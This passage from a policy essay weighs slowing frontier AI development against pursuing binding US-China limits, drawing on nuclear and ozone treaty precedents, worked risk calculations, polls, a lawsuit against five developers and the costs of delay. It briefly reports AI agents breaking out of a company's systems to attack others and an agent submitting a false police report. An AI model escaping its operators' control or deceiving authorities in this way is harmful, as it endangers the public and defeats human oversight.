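The comparison with AI fails in three important ways. Countries can detect an atmospheric nuclear test from far away, but not a training run. The nuclear powers also gave up little by pausing, because each already had the weapons to deter an attack, whereas a leading AI developer that pauses may lose its lead. Most importantly, the world could survive two years of renewed testing between the moratorium and the treaty. But if AI is close to automating AI research, two years of renewed racing could be long enough for somebody to build superintelligence.

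### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The treaties on the ozone layer are a more encouraging example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. Its members agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring, but it did not limit the production of any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase them out completely by 1996.

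The convention was designed as a stepping stone, since it set out how members could add binding protocols. When they were ready to negotiate limits, they already had a forum and a shared body of research. Three other causes mattered. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the convention. The US government was under legal pressure to regulate CFCs at home. The largest American producer, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, partly because US-only rules would have put it at a disadvantage. DuPont's position resembles the Carnegie Endowment's account of why industries accept federal rules.

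AI companies have the same reason to prefer shared limits, but DuPont could sell its customers a substitute for CFCs, and a company that gives up superintelligence has nothing comparable to offer. Superintelligence could also give an army a decisive advantage, which refrigerants never did. The Vienna Convention was a treaty between governments, so it is better evidence about a weak international agreement on AI than about a company's promise.

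The biggest difference between ozone and AI may be timing. Ozone loss was gradual, so governments could start with a cut that was too small and tighten it over the next five years. The ozone hole was a serious warning that still left time to act, and Miotti does not want governments to wait for a similar warning from AI.

Both cases are also famous because a treaty followed. Voluntary measures that did not lead to a treaty get less attention, so two successes are weak evidence of how often partial steps lead to binding rules.

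### A worked comparison of the risks

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on politics. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% if nobody does anything, 16% with partial steps and 4% with a treaty. If partial steps leave a 10% chance of a treaty, the total risk is

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 16% = 14.8%.

Now suppose that people refuse the partial steps and hold out for a treaty, which then has a chance *q* of happening. If it fails, they are left with no protection at all, so the total risk is

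*q* × 4% + (1 − *q*) × 20% = 20% − 16*q*%.

This is below 14.8% only if *q* is above 32.5%, so refusal would have to more than triple the chance of a treaty to be the better choice. If the chance stayed at 10%, the total risk would be 18.4%.

The threshold depends on all four starting numbers. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the other three fixed.

| Number changed | With a lower value, refusal needs a treaty chance above | With a higher value, refusal needs a treaty chance above |
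|---|---|---|
| Risk with no action (20%) | 22.9%, if the risk is 18% | 58.5%, if the risk is 30% |
| Risk with partial steps (16%) | 55%, if the risk is 12% | 15.6%, if the risk is 19% |
| Risk with a treaty (4%) | 28.9%, if the risk is 1% | 46%, if the risk is 10% |
| Chance of a treaty with partial steps (10%) | 25%, if the chance is zero | 47.5%, if the chance is 30% |

Refusal looks best when partial steps achieve little and a treaty would achieve a lot. The row for partial steps matters most for the measures of 2026, because forecasters expect Anthropic's measures to delay dangerous AI by only days or weeks. If partial steps cut the risk from 20% to just 19.9%, refusal is better if it raises the chance of a treaty from 10% to at least 10.6%. By the same reasoning, a measure that does almost nothing directly is still well worth taking if it makes a treaty even slightly more likely. People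 who think partial steps do nothing for safety, as Yudkowsky and Soares nearly do, should judge them entirely by their effect on the chance of binding limits.

The example assumes that a treaty would arrive in time and that somebody could refuse the partial steps, which campaigners cannot do. ControlAI cannot stop Anthropic from waiting 14 days before it uses a new model, but it can decide whether to treat the wait as a success. Lifland welcomes such steps and says in the same post that they are not enough. If that approach kept the benefit of the partial steps and raised the chance of a treaty from 10% to 15%, the total risk in the example would fall from 14.8% to 14.2%.

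## Whether binding limits are achievable and what delay costs

A binding limit that reached every leading developer would need the support of both the United States and China. As of early December 2026, neither government had endorsed a slowdown, although they had begun to talk about AI accidents. Some opponents think a slowdown would be a mistake even if governments could agree on one, because it would delay AI's benefits.

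### The White House and Congress

President Trump treats the pace of AI as a contest with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, as quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He called the chief executives' concerns a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". In keeping with this view, an order he signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

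The administration has stopped frontier models once, however. Also in June, it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because no AI safety law gave it the power. An American president can therefore act quickly against a particular model, but one who fears losing to China is much less likely to use such powers to slow the whole industry.

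The most ambitious proposal in Congress is a bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first part of that definition would be hard to apply, because today's models already beat people at some mental tasks and do badly at others.

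Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A ban or pause would therefore need many Republican votes, or Trump would have to change his mind. A law on testing and outside evaluation looks more achievable. The FRONTIER Act already has a sponsor from each party, and Trump has expressed openness to more guardrails (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

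### What Americans say in polls

In late September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

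About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. So the public cares less about the president's main reason for refusing to slow down than about the danger of losing control of AI, which he dismisses. Two-thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI.

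The public seems closer to Amodei than to the campaigners for a ban. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

People can also think AI is developing too fast without supporting a particular law. A legislator cannot tell from the AP-NORC question how people would feel about a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, or about a pause that hurt their pensions. Neither party has much to gain yet, since 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

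### A lawsuit to stop five developers

Four nonprofits are trying to get a limit from a court instead. On 12 November they filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs say these practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the four groups say that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources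 from other work.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face and lists later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is a good argument for preventing such an incident instead of relying on compensation, which nobody could collect after human extinction.

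By 13 November no company had filed a response and no court had ruled. The plaintiffs are asking for a lot, because a judge would have to halt much of an industry over harms that have mostly not happened yet. A win would put a binding limit on five leading developers without an act of Congress, but it would not bind Chinese companies, and the defendants would certainly appeal. The suit could also make executives more careful about what they say in public, since their warnings are now evidence against them.

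### How far ahead the United States is

Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot", but most estimates put its lead in AI models at around six months. MIRI gave that figure in late 2025, and comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro gives about the same lead for released models. The lead in chips is longer. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

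A six-month lead now gives a larger advantage in capability than it used to. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a model six months ahead could do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival could. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, it could do tasks about 3.2 times as long.

How long America would keep its lead during a slowdown depends on how much China's progress relies on America's. Suppose American companies had a six-month lead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies continued at full speed. The Chinese companies would gain half a month of progress every month and catch up after a year. By then the slowdown would have delayed American AI by only six months, and Amodei asks for at least a year. But if Chinese progress also slowed by a third, because there were fewer American advances to copy, catching up would take three years. American companies could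 then get Amodei's extra year, which takes two years at half speed, without losing the lead.

Bessent fears the first case. The second is plausible if much of China's progress comes from distillation and stolen algorithms, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much does.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese officials speak about the danger more readily than Trump does. When President Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In neither statement did he call for slower development. A government could sincerely want control over AI and still want its companies to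 catch up as fast as possible.

The most concrete result so far is the incident hotline, which China and the US agreed to set up during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. They also established a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The governments have not said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the plan for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The hotline could prevent a runaway AI agent from triggering a war,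 but it would do little about an AI system that people could no longer stop, except give the other government some warning.

Bessent expected the dialogue to go further, saying in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list that subject. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, Gilad Abiri also proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system.

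After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account, which Xiong's article reproduces, does not mention a military agreement. Such a rule would still let companies build more capable models at any speed.

### Whether export controls help or hinder a deal

American limits on chip sales contribute to both America's lead over China and the distrust between them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides still disagreed over chips and export controls after the meeting.

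Amodei wants to keep the chip export controls while seeking coordination with China. The controls could extend the American lead, which would let American companies slow down for longer before Chinese companies caught up. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, and those inspections would be easier if China had fewer advanced chips to find.

The argument that chip controls hinder a deal starts with how China sees them. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts told the Communist Party tabloid Global Times that Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't share the aim of containing China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and both publications have reasons to present American motives this way. But an American proposal to freeze progress while the United States is ahead and still restricting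 China's access to chips would fit the accusation fairly well.

Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese firms had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own supply. Once they succeed, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have to track chips through a second supply chain. So the controls are probably most useful to a deal in the next few years, and governments that want one have reason to use them before China has its own supply.

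### What leaders told the United Nations

World leaders discussed AI at the opening of the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

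That Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre.

These statements show that many governments would support a limit if the United States and China proposed one, but not that those governments could impose one themselves. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and all the leading developers are in those two countries. Other governments have some influence through trade. They could ban the sale of unsafe models in their markets, as Aguirre proposes, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make advanced chips.

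Trump said in Shenzhen in November that the United States still opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The case against slowing down at all

Some opponents don't believe in the danger. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the risks overblown, and Trump told him in a live phone call that robots were not going to take over the world. For someone who puts extinction risk near zero, a slowdown meant to prevent extinction has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that agents have already broken out of a leading company's systems and attacked others, and that most researchers in the large survey put the chance of extinction or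 a comparable disaster at a few per cent or more.

Other objections apply even if the danger is real.

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that careless or authoritarian developers would gain. Amodei accepts part of this argument, which is why he rejects a pause. It is a good objection to an American slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead, but a much weaker one to an agreement that China joins and both sides can check. A democracy that won the race could also still lose control of its AI.

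**Rules would protect the companies that are already ahead.** Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", where companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He added that the companies could slow down without permission if they were frightened, and he suspected that they also feared lawsuits over damage their products might cause. Trump argued almost the opposite, that strong regulation would bankrupt the same companies.

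Which companies benefit depends on the rule. Licences and audits have fixed costs that Google can afford more easily than a small company can. A compute cap or a waiting period for models that advance the frontier mostly slows the leaders and lets smaller rivals catch up. Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but it may just lose its place to a less careful one.

**Karnofsky worried that progress would catch up after a temporary ban on large training runs.** If computing power grew 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes, companies would have almost eight times as much after a two-year ban. They could then make years of progress in months, with less time to study each step.

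If AI development caught up completely after a two-year pause, the pause would not delay AI that would otherwise have arrived after it ended, but it would delay by almost two years any AI that would otherwise have arrived in its first weeks. Governments could reduce the jump after the pause by limiting research and chip production during it and raising the limit gradually afterwards. A slump in demand would also reduce chip production.

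**Slowing AI would hurt the economy.** Investment in AI could make up as much as 2.5% of US output next year, according to Martin. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and a sudden stop could cause a recession. The damage would depend on what the limit covered. A cap on research that let companies use their research chips to serve customers would hurt investment less than a ban on large data centres.

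### What it costs to postpone AI's benefits

The medical argument is the most serious of these, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might be able to prevent most of those deaths. In his work on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares developing it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine.

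His simplest calculation compares two life expectancies. Let *L*₀ be the number of years an average person has left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number with a safe one, and *p* the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or *p* < 1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁.

Bostrom uses 40 years for *L*₀ and 1,400 for *L*₁. The second figure is roughly how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy young adult. With these values, the formula favours building superintelligence at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would only double people's remaining years to 80, the limit falls to 50%.

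This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas most people who want a slowdown want to build it later and more safely. For them, what matters is how much a delay lowers the risk. Call the risk now *p*₀, the risk after a year's wait *p*₁, and the chance that a person dies of ordinary causes during that year *m*. Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting is better for people alive today if

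(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀.

Worldwide, *m* is about 0.75%. If the risk is 20% now, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. That is a small reduction to require, since a year's delay lowers the risk by 2 points even if a working alignment method is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years.

The longer a ban lasts, the more risk it must remove to benefit people alive today. At a death rate of 0.75% a year, about a fifth of them would die during a thirty-year ban. If the risk was 20% to begin with, a ban that removed all of it would leave their chance of living to benefit from superintelligence unchanged at about 80%. If the risk was 50%, the same ban would raise that chance from 50% to about 80%. MIRI puts the risk far higher than 50%, so a ban of several decades is consistent with its beliefs. Somebody who accepts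 MacAskill's range of 1% to 40% would usually want a shorter one.

The calculation ignores that people alive today would age during a ban, so more than a fifth of them would die. It also ignores that narrow medical AI, which would remain legal under MIRI's draft agreement, could save some of them, and that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. The largest omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits for some of them, so anyone who gives their lives much weight will accept a far longer wait.

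People who want long bans therefore have to show that the extra years would lower the risk enough to make up for the deaths. Supporters of the companies' current measures have much less to prove, because those measures delay AI's benefits by days or weeks. For the same reason, these supporters cannot claim that the delay itself lowers the risk much.

### What it costs to wait for protection

Delay also adds risk if development continues during negotiations, because AI companies could build something lethal in the years governments may take to agree on limits. The nuclear powers agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty almost five years after the Geneva talks opened, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years after the Vienna Convention.

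Suppose, using invented figures, that continued development carries a 0.5% chance of extinction each month and that partial steps would halve that chance.

| Length of the talks | Chance that a person alive today dies of ordinary causes during a full pause | Extinction risk if development continues | Extinction risk with partial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 26.0% | 13.9% |

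On these numbers, pausing during the talks is by far the best choice for people alive today, provided the pause removes the risk and China joins it. About 0.06% of the population dies each month from ordinary causes, so a pause justifies postponing AI's benefits if it removes an extinction risk of more than about 0.06% a month. People who would let development continue during the talks need to argue that the risk is lower than that, or that the pause would not work.

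The table also gives campaigners a reason not to refuse partial steps during the talks. If talks take five years and those steps halve the monthly risk, refusing them adds 12 percentage points to the total risk. But nobody has shown that Anthropic's measures reduce the monthly risk by close to half, so refusing those would give up much less protection.

### What could change the odds

Another serious accident is the most likely cause of binding limits. Garekar judged in September that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before one. Relying on an accident is a poor plan, because people may forget a small one, and it may be too late for limits once a large one happens. The attack on Hugging Face led to UN hearings and a lawsuit but did not persuade Trump.

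In the United States, the new Congress could pass a law on testing and evaluators in 2027, particularly if enough Republicans notice that more than half their voters think AI is moving too fast. A court order against the five companies would have a more sudden effect but is much less likely. Martin points out, however, that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to investors at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason not to slow down.

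The next opportunity for the two governments is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested in EconoTimes that a realistic start might be limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even those. An agreed definition of a reportable incident would be a small sign that the dialogue was working, and a joint method for testing models before release would be a larger one. Further chip restrictions, or an American slowdown that Beijing saw as a trick to keep China behind, would make a deal harder.
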